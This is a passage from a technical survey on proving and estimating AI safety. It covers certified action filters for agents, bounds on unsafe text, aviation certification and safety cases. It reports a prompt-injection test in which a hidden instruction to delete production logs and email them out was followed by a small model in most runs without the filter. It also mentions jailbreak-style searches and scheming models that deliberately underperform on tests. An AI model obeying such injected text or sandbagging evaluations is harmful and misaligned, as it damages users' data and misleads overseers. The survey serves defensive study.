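The value is 1 once the harm has happened and 0 once the agent has stopped safely. Because the maximum covers every permitted action, the result holds for any language model behind the filter, including an adversarial one.

The probabilities $P$ are unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and use the worst values that the data can't rule out. For example, with 4,000 observations of each action, two possible outcomes, 96 combinations of state and action and a 5% overall risk of error, the worst-case probability of the worse outcome can be about 3.2 percentage points above the estimate. If the logs contain too few examples of an action, the calculation uses the worst outcome that engineers have listed for it.

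That rule mattered in a simulated file system whose logs contained no harmful sequences. A filter that took the logs at face value certified zero risk, but a hostile controller caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter prevented the harm by forbidding 4.2% of the combinations.

Seven controllers, six of them language models, ran behind the same filter and produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs. Some runs included a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, a 7-billion-parameter model followed the instruction in 31 of 39 such runs. With the filter, it never succeeded in carrying it out, and it completed its normal task just as often.

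The proof requires the chosen facts to include everything in the transcript that affects what an action will do next. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about user confirmation, a statistical test on the logs detected the omission in four of the seven cases it could check. But passing the test doesn't prove the list of facts is complete.

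## Bounding the probability of unsafe text

Nobody can compute the set of all prompts that lead to unsafe answers, but an analyst can check whether a particular prompt belongs to it. A prompt belongs to the set if its probability of producing an unsafe answer exceeds the threshold $\tau$. An upper bound on this probability below $\tau$ proves that the prompt is outside the set, and a lower bound above $\tau$ proves that it is inside.

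### Sampling one prompt many times

The simplest method is to run the model on the prompt $n$ times, count the unsafe answers and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. With $x$ failures, the upper limit $\bar p$ of a 95% interval is the failure rate at which a count of $x$ or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}\bar p^{\,k}(1-\bar p)^{n-k} = 0.025.$$

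The lower limit comes from the same equation for $x$ or more failures. If there are no failures in $n$ answers, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is $1 - 0.025^{1/n}$, which is 26% for 12 answers and 3.6% for 100.

A tester who needs only an upper limit on the failure rate can assign the whole 5% risk of error to that limit. Showing that the rate is below one in a million then takes $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-10^{-6})$, or about three million answers with no failures. At 128 tokens per answer, that is about 380 million tokens for a single prompt. Scenario optimisation uses the same formula for simulations with no failures.

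The interval also requires independent samples, and it no longer holds if the tester tries several systems on the same data and reports only the best. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, where they choose instructions for a language model that blocks attacks. They use Clopper–Pearson bounds on the share of attacks that the model misses with each candidate, and divide the allowed risk equally among the candidates, as one could among RF-ProVe's boxes. This correction isn't enough if someone rewrites the instructions after seeing the results, so a second version of their method limits how much information from the test data reaches the rewriting process.

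### Adding up unsafe branches

Sampling gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of unsafe text until one of the samples is unsafe. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead get a positive lower bound from the model's token probabilities. They treat the possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability that the model's answer starts with those tokens.

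The method needs a judge that, whenever it labels the beginning of an answer unsafe, also labels every continuation unsafe. The search can then stop at an unsafe beginning and count the whole branch. Suppose the model starts its answer with "Sure" with probability 0.001 and then writes an unsafe phrase with probability 0.5. That branch adds 0.0005 to the lower bound. If the search finds another unsafe branch with probability 0.0001, the bound rises to 0.0006.

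The sum is a sound lower bound because the branches don't overlap and the unexplored part of the tree can only add to the true probability. The bound holds however the search chooses its branches, as long as it counts each one only once. The published pseudocode doesn't remove a branch after counting it in the final phase, so a reimplementation should add that step.

To find unsafe branches quickly, Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. The difference between the average internal vectors of the two groups gives a "harmful" direction $v$. The search always expands the unfinished text $y$ with the highest score

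$$\Big(\frac{b}{\text{length of } y} + \sum_{l}\cos\big(v, r_l(y)\big)\Big)\,P(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r_l(y)$ is the model's vector at layer $l$, and the cosine measures how closely that vector points in the harmful direction. The constant $b$ gives short texts a chance even if they look harmless at first. The search spends half its budget this way and the other half on completing the most promising answers, always with the most likely next token.

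Seven experiments tested Phi-4, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with requests for help with crimes or dangerous materials. In six of them, the judge checks for words on a list, so it may also flag a harmless mention. Each run had a budget of 1,000 tokens. The lower bounds ranged from zero to about $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$, and the smallest positive one was about $8 \times 10^{-40}$. The table compares four results with plain sampling on the same budget, which was enough for 11 to 95 complete answers, depending on their length.

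| Model and request | Sampling, 95% interval | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0 to 26% | $2 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 to 5% | $4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first request | 2.4% to 21% | $4 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second request | 2.7% to 24% | $6 \times 10^{-16}$ |

The last two rows show how loose the tree's bound can be. On the final request, about 10% of the sampled answers were unsafe, and sampling gave a lower limit nearly 50 trillion times higher than the tree's bound. The tree's bound has only the small advantage here of holding with certainty rather than with 95% confidence. The tree is more useful when sampling finds no unsafe answers. In one experiment, it found an unlikely opening token after which the model consistently gave a harmful answer.

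### Which sampler the bound covers

Nazeri and colleagues define the failure probability for the model's full distribution, but their pseudocode uses next-token probabilities computed with a set temperature and top-K truncation. The temperature divides every token's score before the softmax, so a low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Top-K truncation keeps only the $K$ most probable tokens, here 10 or 20. The pseudocode then expands every token with a probability above zero, which suggests that the truncated probabilities have been scaled up to sum to one.

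If an analysis keeps only the most likely tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, its bound is sound for the truncated sampler but not necessarily for the full one. Suppose the top ten tokens hold 95% of the probability at each step. Rescaling then multiplies the probability of a 20-token branch by $(1/0.95)^{20}$, or about 2.8. An analyst who wants a bound for the full sampler can multiply the original probabilities instead.

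A tiny positive lower bound is also more informative for a truncated sampler. Full sampling gives every answer a positive probability, so a lower bound of $10^{-39}$ adds almost nothing. Truncation can make a failure impossible, and a positive lower bound proves that the failure is still possible for this prompt.

### The matching upper bound

The same tree gives an upper bound. If $S$ contains the finished answers that the judge has found safe, then

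$$p \ \le\ 1 - \sum_{y \in S} P(y \mid x),$$

because in the worst case everything else is unsafe. Only finished answers count, since an unfinished answer that is safe so far may still become unsafe. An unsafe answer can therefore settle a whole branch after a few tokens, while a safe one has to run to the end.

This keeps the upper bound close to one for long answers. If the likeliest token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, the likeliest 128-token answer has a probability of $0.9^{128}$, about one in 700,000. A budget of 1,000 tokens is enough for seven such answers, so the upper bound stays above 0.99999. The bound falls faster for short, predictable refusals. A ten-token refusal with a probability of 0.99 at each step alone accounts for about 90% of the probability. But to prove a failure rate below one in a million, the search would have to find safe answers that account for more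 than 99.9999% of it.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute both bounds for answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens. Their method always expands the most probable unfinished text. They prove that no other order needs fewer model runs to resolve every text with a probability above a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. At any length, fewer than $1/\epsilon$ texts can be that probable, because their probabilities can't add up to more than one. This keeps the work manageable, but the unresolved texts can still have a large total probability even though each is unlikely.

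One test used 300 prompts that combined a request to continue a provocative text with instructions meant to bring out toxic language. A classifier evaluated the answers, which had at most 32 tokens each. Checking a prompt took about two minutes. The table gives the average bounds on the probability of a toxic answer.

| Model | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9% | 32% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21% | 43% |
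| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 99.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 98% |

These bounds are good enough to compare models, and they prove that Qwen3-4B is at least 90% safe on 142 of the 300 prompts. They come nowhere near proving that the probability of unsafe text is below one in a million. Part of the gap comes from a shortcut that drops the least likely tokens, up to 1% of the probability at each step. Wadhwa and colleagues count the dropped probability as unresolved, so their bounds hold for the full sampler at temperature 1, but over 32 steps the dropped probability can add up to about 28%.

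They also built a faster version of Nazeri and colleagues' method. With the same budget, this version proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did, and it can't prove any prompt safe because it gives no upper bound on the probability of unsafe text.

### Importance sampling with an unsafe model

Analysts can estimate much lower probabilities if they give up the guarantee. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first show how many failures ordinary tests miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

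To avoid drawing so many samples, they take answers from an unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference. This is called importance sampling. If $r(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the unsafe version writes the answer $y$, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, the estimate from $k$ answers is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{r(y_i \mid x)}\,J(y_i).$$

Suppose the unsafe version writes a certain harmful answer with probability 0.2 and the original writes it with probability 0.00001. Each time the answer appears in samples from the unsafe version, it counts as 0.00001 / 0.2 = 0.00005 of a failure. It appears in about a fifth of the samples, so its average contribution is about 0.00001, which matches the original's probability of writing it.

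Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by weakening the internal direction associated with refusals. The estimate is right on average if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer the original can. But if the unsafe version rarely produces the harmful answers that the original is most likely to produce, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the two models' token probabilities, or by switching to the original model after the first few tokens.

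The estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and matched its results from 10,000 samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around $10^{-4}$. The comparison left out requests with no failures in the 10,000 samples, so it couldn't test very low estimates such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$. The reference values are also rough, since ten failures in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%.

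### Random prompts instead of random answers

So far the prompt has been fixed, and the randomness has come from sampling the model's tokens. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead draws prompts at random, uses greedy decoding, and estimates how often the model's next token is a particular rare one. This estimate is a probability over the whole distribution of prompts, so it doesn't show which prompts produce the token.

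They tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random prompt. To find the true probabilities, which lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts. Each estimator could use only about 65,000.

Two of the estimators apply importance sampling to prompts. One makes individual tokens that favour the target more likely to be sampled, while the other changes a prompt one token at a time and can use combinations of tokens. Both give an estimate of zero if they find no prompt that triggers the target.

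Quadratic logit decomposition estimates the probability of a target output without having to find an input that produces it. It records the model's final internal vector for each prompt, splits every vector into two uncorrelated parts, and combines each first part with each second part. This turns 65,000 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, though uncorrelated parts need not be. Wu and Hilton illustrate how this kind of reasoning can work where a search would fail with a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the model's output as random.

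The table converts their squared errors for the four-layer model into typical factors, assuming natural logarithms.

| Estimator | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | factor of 14 |
| Normal curve fitted to the target's score gap | factor of 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | factor of 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | factor of 7 |
| Importance sampling, whole prompts | factor of 5 |

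These errors are optimistic because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, which is the most dangerous kind of error in a safety test. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

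Parulekar and Liu propose an alternative that reaches a rare event in stages. Their method starts with many internal vectors, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes altered copies of them and repeats. If each stage keeps a tenth of the vectors, eight stages reach an event with probability $10^{-8}$. The method's estimates were less biased than those from quadratic logit decomposition but more scattered, and the better method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. All these tests concern a single token from a very small model.

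### Forecasting from the worst prompts seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, combine both kinds of chance. They measure the failure probability of each prompt in a small test, then predict the highest one in a much larger deployment. Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for large $n$

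$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-c},$$

with constants $C$ and $c$ that they fit to the ten worst prompts in the test.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-6}$. The tenfold increase in prompts has multiplied the exponent by 0.75, from $-8$ to $-6$. The next two tenfold increases should bring it to $-4.5$ and then to about $-3.4$. The forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 is therefore about 0.0004, although no tested prompt had a failure probability close to that.

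Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 generated prompts about dangerous substances to forecast the highest probability of harmful output among up to 90,000 prompts. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. If the average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and looked for useful instructions, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude.

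Angell and colleagues also used their importance-sampling estimates to forecast the worst case for 309 requests with 25 rewordings each. The forecasts were accurate, but the team split the rewordings at random into test and deployment sets, so nearly every request appeared in both. This made the task easier than predicting failures on new requests.

### Users who search for failures

A bound for one prompt also covers repeated attempts with that prompt. If the failure probability is at most one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tries is at most 0.1%. But the bound doesn't apply if the user changes the wording. For one harmful request, Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4 would fail about once in a million answers. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, none of which was designed as an attack, they estimated a failure probability of 19%.

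An average failure rate over random prompts also understates the risk from a user who searches for failures. If one prompt in a billion always produces an unsafe answer and the rest never do, the average failure rate is one in a billion, but a user who finds that prompt succeeds every time. Such a search can take far fewer model runs than random sampling. Wu and Hilton's best estimator for the four-layer model is an adapted jailbreak algorithm, and with tens of thousands of runs it can find prompts that random sampling would need millions or billions of runs to find.

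Adding known attacks to the prompt distribution helps only with those attacks. Wadhwa and colleagues added a collection of adversarial instructions and found, with 95% confidence, that each of five models had more than a 10% chance of leaking a private email address on at least 42% of the resulting prompts. A user can still invent an instruction that isn't in the collection. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt.

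Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives every possible prompt a nonzero probability. In principle, this could cover a user who searches for failing prompts, because under greedy decoding, no prompt fails if the total failure probability is lower than the probability of the least likely prompt. For 20-token prompts drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the analyst would have to prove that the total failure probability is below $10^{-100}$. The estimators have been tested only on probabilities down to $10^{-9}$, and they don't give upper bounds.

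## What a computed set is worth in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from one overall claim, such as "this shuttle bus will not hit the wall at the end of its route", divides it into smaller claims, and explains why together they are enough to establish it. Each of the smallest claims needs its own evidence, such as a proof, a test report or a maintenance record. A computed set is evidence for only one of these smaller claims.

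### A case for one shuttle

Suppose a neural network controls the brakes of a driverless shuttle that starts its approach 150 m from the wall at 20 m/s. The engineers have proved that the network always brakes at 1.6 to 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the outer set therefore ends 125 m from the wall, as it did for the car in the first section.

The permitted start lies outside this set, so the shuttle can't crash in the model. To reach a conclusion about the real shuttle, the case needs five more claims:

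1. The failure set contains every harm that the case has to rule out.
2. The real shuttle moves as the model predicts.
3. In service, every approach starts from a permitted state.
4. The network on the shuttle is the one that the engineers analysed.
5. Rounding errors in the computer arithmetic don't break the proof.

If a reviewer has a 1% doubt about each of these, the doubt about the whole case can be as high as 5%, and a better proof would not reduce it because the proof is already certain.

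### Harms, models and operating ranges

The shuttle's failure set is $d \le 0$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall. A standing passenger who falls when the network brakes at 4 m/s² gets hurt without the shuttle ever entering that set. As Manganaris and colleagues point out, a system that behaves "as desired" is an ambiguous goal until somebody specifies it formally. One language for this is signal temporal logic, which can state requirements over a period of time. For a 60-second approach with braking $a$, the engineers could write

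$$\square_{[0,60]}\,(d > 0 \ \wedge\ a \le 2),$$

which means that at every moment the shuttle is short of the wall and brakes at no more than 2 m/s². Their present bounds are too wide to prove the second condition. And no proof can show that the formula is complete, since it omits, for example, a door that opens while the shuttle is moving. Engineers look for such omissions by studying accident records and asking people who know the system. With chatbots the omissions can be much larger, as BRT-Align's failure set showed by leaving out polite instructions for making a poison.

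The model may also be wrong about the motion. Suppose it assumes level ground, but the last stretch of road slopes down by 5%. Gravity cancels about 0.5 m/s² of the braking, so the guaranteed minimum deceleration falls to 1.1 m/s² and the outer set grows to 182 m. The start at 150 m is no longer proven safe. A sensor that reports the wall half a second late adds another 10 m.

Test stops on the real road can give only statistical support for the figure of 1.6 m/s². If 299 independent stops all reach it, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of stops under the same conditions will. Any proof that uses the figure also depends on that statistical claim.

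Aviation engineers call the permitted range of conditions the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes it as a key part of the developer's argument, since it also guides the choice of training data. If the shuttle arrives at 25 m/s, it may need up to 195 m to stop. The proof is still correct but doesn't cover that approach. A monitor can enforce a speed limit by triggering an emergency brake, although the case then needs evidence about both. Limits on conditions that the shuttle can't measure, such as thin ice, are much harder to enforce.

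### The network that is actually installed

Engineers usually train a network on a powerful computer and then convert it to run on a small one. They may remove some connections, store the weights with fewer bits, or switch to a faster way of multiplying matrices. If these changes lower the shuttle's minimum braking from 1.6 to 1.3 m/s², the outer set grows to 154 m and now contains the start at 150 m.

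The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. Under it, applicants have to identify every change made to a model after training and verify that none has damaged the properties established earlier. EASA expects this verification to require specific techniques, such as formal methods. Applicants must also assess differences between the training and operating platforms, including their mathematical libraries, unless they run the complete verification on the final version, on the hardware it will use in operation.

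That exception is the cleanest way to close the gap. Another is to prove that the two versions never differ by more than a known amount. If their braking differs by at most 0.1 m/s², the engineers can lower the minimum to 1.5 m/s². The outer set then ends at 133 m, still short of the start. Either way, they have to repeat part of the work after an update. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that in Europe a change of platform requires a new impact analysis, and an earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

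### Rounding errors

Most neural network verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds after almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, an activation function equal to $x/(1+|x|)$. In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as $x$ rises. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.0000029 gives about 0.93749994. The computer can't store 16.0000029 exactly, so it rounds the denominator up to 16.0000038, which makes the quotient too small.

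A proof that relies on the output never falling would therefore be wrong for the installed network. Rounding errors can also accumulate, and Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which these errors were large enough to invalidate many proofs from neural network verifiers.

General software verifiers can take rounding into account because they analyse the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest, so about a fifth of the verdicts were wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and supplying explicit code for the mathematical functions hardly helped. Most of the tools had improved sharply between 2023 and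 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark.

An engineer has to choose between tools that handle larger networks but ignore rounding and tools that model rounding but rarely finish. A practical compromise is to bound the rounding error separately and add it to the network's output bounds.

For the shuttle, this would make little difference. An error of 0.001 m/s² in the braking moves the edge of the outer set by 8 cm, and the start has a margin of 25 m. Rounding is more dangerous when a network chooses between options. If the scores for a left turn and a right turn are almost equal, an error in the seventh decimal place can make the network choose the other direction.

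### What each kind of result supports

The table ranks the results from earlier sections by how strong a claim each supports in a safety case. The first two hold only for the model used in the calculation.

| Result | Claim it can support | Claim it can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Sound outer set of failures | no permitted start leads to failure | a particular start outside the set is unsafe |
| Sound inner set of failures | every start in the set leads to failure | every permitted start is safe |
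| Statistical guarantee | with a stated confidence, at most a stated share of random starts fail | failures are more common than that among such starts |
| Learned monitor with test scores | the monitor caught a stated share of the failures in a test | the monitor catches every failure, if it missed one |

Only the outer set can support a claim about every permitted start. The inner set ranks second because it can only refute such a claim, though just as conclusively. A sound lower bound on the probability of unsafe text can likewise refute a safety claim about a single prompt. An engineer can check the inner set's refutation by running the real system from one start in that set, much as Bak and Tran replayed their collisions.

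A statistical guarantee can sound stronger than it is. If it limits failures to one in 1,000 approaches and the shuttle makes 200 approaches a day, it would allow a crash every five days on average, even if the tests matched real traffic perfectly. The guarantee is more useful as evidence for one of the supporting claims, such as the one about minimum braking.

A learned monitor can reduce the remaining risk. If the shuttle's controller fails once in 10,000 approaches and a monitor catches 90% of the failures in time to prevent a crash, the crash rate falls to one in 100,000. But the monitor has to catch the same share of failures in service as it did in the test. BRT-Align's high detection rate for Llama2-7b, for example, applies to one set of prompts and one definition of harm. It also came with many false alarms.

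The order in the table doesn't determine which result an engineer should trust more in a given case. A sound outer set for an inaccurate model may be weaker evidence than a few hundred tests of the real shuttle, because each test includes the actual slope, brakes, software and rounding. A good safety case uses both, because the proof covers starting states that nobody tested and the tests can reveal mistakes in the proof's assumptions.

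### When the outer set is too large

If the engineers can prove only that the network brakes at 1 m/s² or more, the outer set at 20 m/s extends to 200 m. That set contains the start at 150 m, so they can't prove that start is safe.

They could narrow the claim instead. At 17 m/s the outer set ends at about 145 m, so they could permit a start at 150 m with a lower speed limit. They could also start the approach beyond 200 m. If the timetable requires 20 m/s and the road is only 150 m long, neither option helps, and the computed set supports no useful claim.

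The set's volume matters less than where it lies. HyBReach-MILP's outer set for the aircraft attitude benchmark filled about 63% of the operating domain, but it could still prove safety if every permitted starting state were in the other 37%. A set that fills 0.02% of the domain can't prove safety if the vehicle has to start inside it. A safety filter that uses an oversized set also overrides the controller in harmless states, which may make the vehicle too slow or jerky to use.

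### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation grades each piece of software or hardware by the worst effect of its failure, from level A for catastrophic effects to level E for none. At the higher levels, developers of ordinary software have to show that their tests exercise all the code. Full coverage means little for a neural network because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues note, every neuron takes some part in processing every input, so a single test can reach 100%. Authorities need other evidence that the network behaves properly between the tested inputs, and a computed set could provide it.

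EASA's 2024 concept paper calls formal methods promising for showing that a network is robust, but adds that they appear "limited to local evaluations", such as small changes around one input. This limit fits image networks better than small controllers, which Bak and Tran, and Teuber and colleagues, had analysed over whole operating ranges. In a much more modest use that EASA suggests, a solver searches for inputs that make the network fail, and the developer adds them to the training data. This may improve the network but doesn't prove anything about the inputs the solver didn't find.

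EASA had already tried formal methods in a joint study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, summarised in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*. The study used a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. The team used formal and statistical techniques to help check the data, the network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended. They concluded that the tools need further development to handle larger problems. This network was also an easier case than a controller, because it doesn't steer anything and ground crews use its estimate to plan maintenance. EASA later chose drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu as one of three test cases for a larger research project.

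The binding rules are still in preparation. EASA drafted its first proposal in response to the European Union's AI Act and published it in November 2025. It sets general standards for AI that assists people or works alongside them. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation. Comments on that draft closed on August 12.

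The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its target date has slipped from June 2026 to December 31, and it was still a draft in late October, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and don't change afterwards, and only up to level C, according to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The ACAS Xu prototype networks would meet the training condition because they learned from a table of scores, but a controller trained by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, would not. EUROCAE plans a study of the gaps for reinforcement learning by June 2027.

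The limit at level C matters even more for backward reachability. A network whose error could bring down an aircraft would normally belong at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the standards group has not agreed on any guidance for those levels, and that EASA will at first reject applications with learned parts at either level. The networks for which a safety proof matters most therefore have no agreed route to approval yet, even with a proof.

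The US Federal Aviation Administration prefers to learn from individual projects. It has agreed with Collins on a method for certifying a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. This is a level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins's submission described the network's operating range, training data and test results. The agency is concerned that the joint standard focuses on the development process instead of the finished network. It wants direct evidence of properties such as the network's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. A computed set is direct evidence if it describes the installed version of the network.

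None of this guidance yet specifies how much evidence is enough. NASA (2024) lists the evidence that is relevant and necessary for learned components in aircraft, but does not define what would be sufficient.

### Evidence for frontier AI models

Developers of large general-purpose models have begun to borrow the safety case from engineering, but they support it with very different evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sets out an argument that a model can't give attackers meaningful help with cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways the model might cause harm, chooses tasks that stand in for the difficult steps, and tests whether the model can do them.

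In the table's terms, poor performance on these tasks is like a series of clean runs. It supports the claim only if the tasks represent the real attack and the testers have brought out the model's full ability. One success by a user with a better prompt would refute the claim.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, also from 2024, considers a harder problem, because a scheming model hides its real aims from its developers and might deliberately do badly on a test. Balesni and colleagues propose showing that the model cannot scheme, or cannot cause serious harm by scheming, and they acknowledge that such arguments rest on assumptions not yet confirmed.

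Neither proposal uses a computed set of unsafe prompts, which is unsurprising because the certified methods are far from handling a full language model. Analyzing the software around the model is a more realistic way to get proofs. For example, Baheri and Wei's filter could support the claim that an agent's permitted actions rarely cause a listed harm, if the filter's list of facts is complete.

### The dispute over guaranteed safety

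Some researchers think that testing will never be enough for very capable AI and that developers should aim for proofs. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out this position in 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability instead of a certainty.

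Backward reachability already has this form on a small scale. For the two aircraft, the world model is the equations of flight, the specification is a separation of 500 ft, and the verifier is the backward search. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to AI systems that act in much more complicated environments.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that this extension will fail mainly because of the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to use. Even with such rules, a system would need accurate data about the current state of the world to derive a strong guarantee. The shuttle example has the same problem, with its unknown slope and thin ice, but far fewer unknowns.

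Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One kind of proposal needs a mathematical model of biology, and Hatfield-Dodds compares requiring one to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists still don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work. Developers who built AI only for that purpose would also struggle to compete with those who built generally capable AI.

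Supporters of formal guarantees accept many of these difficulties but still think guarantees are worth pursuing. They expect much more powerful attackers over the coming decade, which would make ordinary testing less adequate, and they expect AI to make proofs much easier to produce. AI systems have become far better at mathematics since 2024, so the difficulty of finding proofs is a weaker objection than it was. But better theorem proving doesn't supply missing empirical facts, such as what an unfamiliar molecule does in the body.

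An incomplete world model can still give a sound guarantee if it treats every effect that scientists can't predict as possibly harmful, just as an outer set includes states that the analyst can't rule out. But such a model might forbid almost every new drug, and the guarantee would then be no more useful than the 200 m set on a 150 m road. Engineers can often write a cautious model that still permits useful work for aircraft motion, robot movements and computer code. Nobody has shown that they can do this for an AI that designs molecules or advises millions of people.
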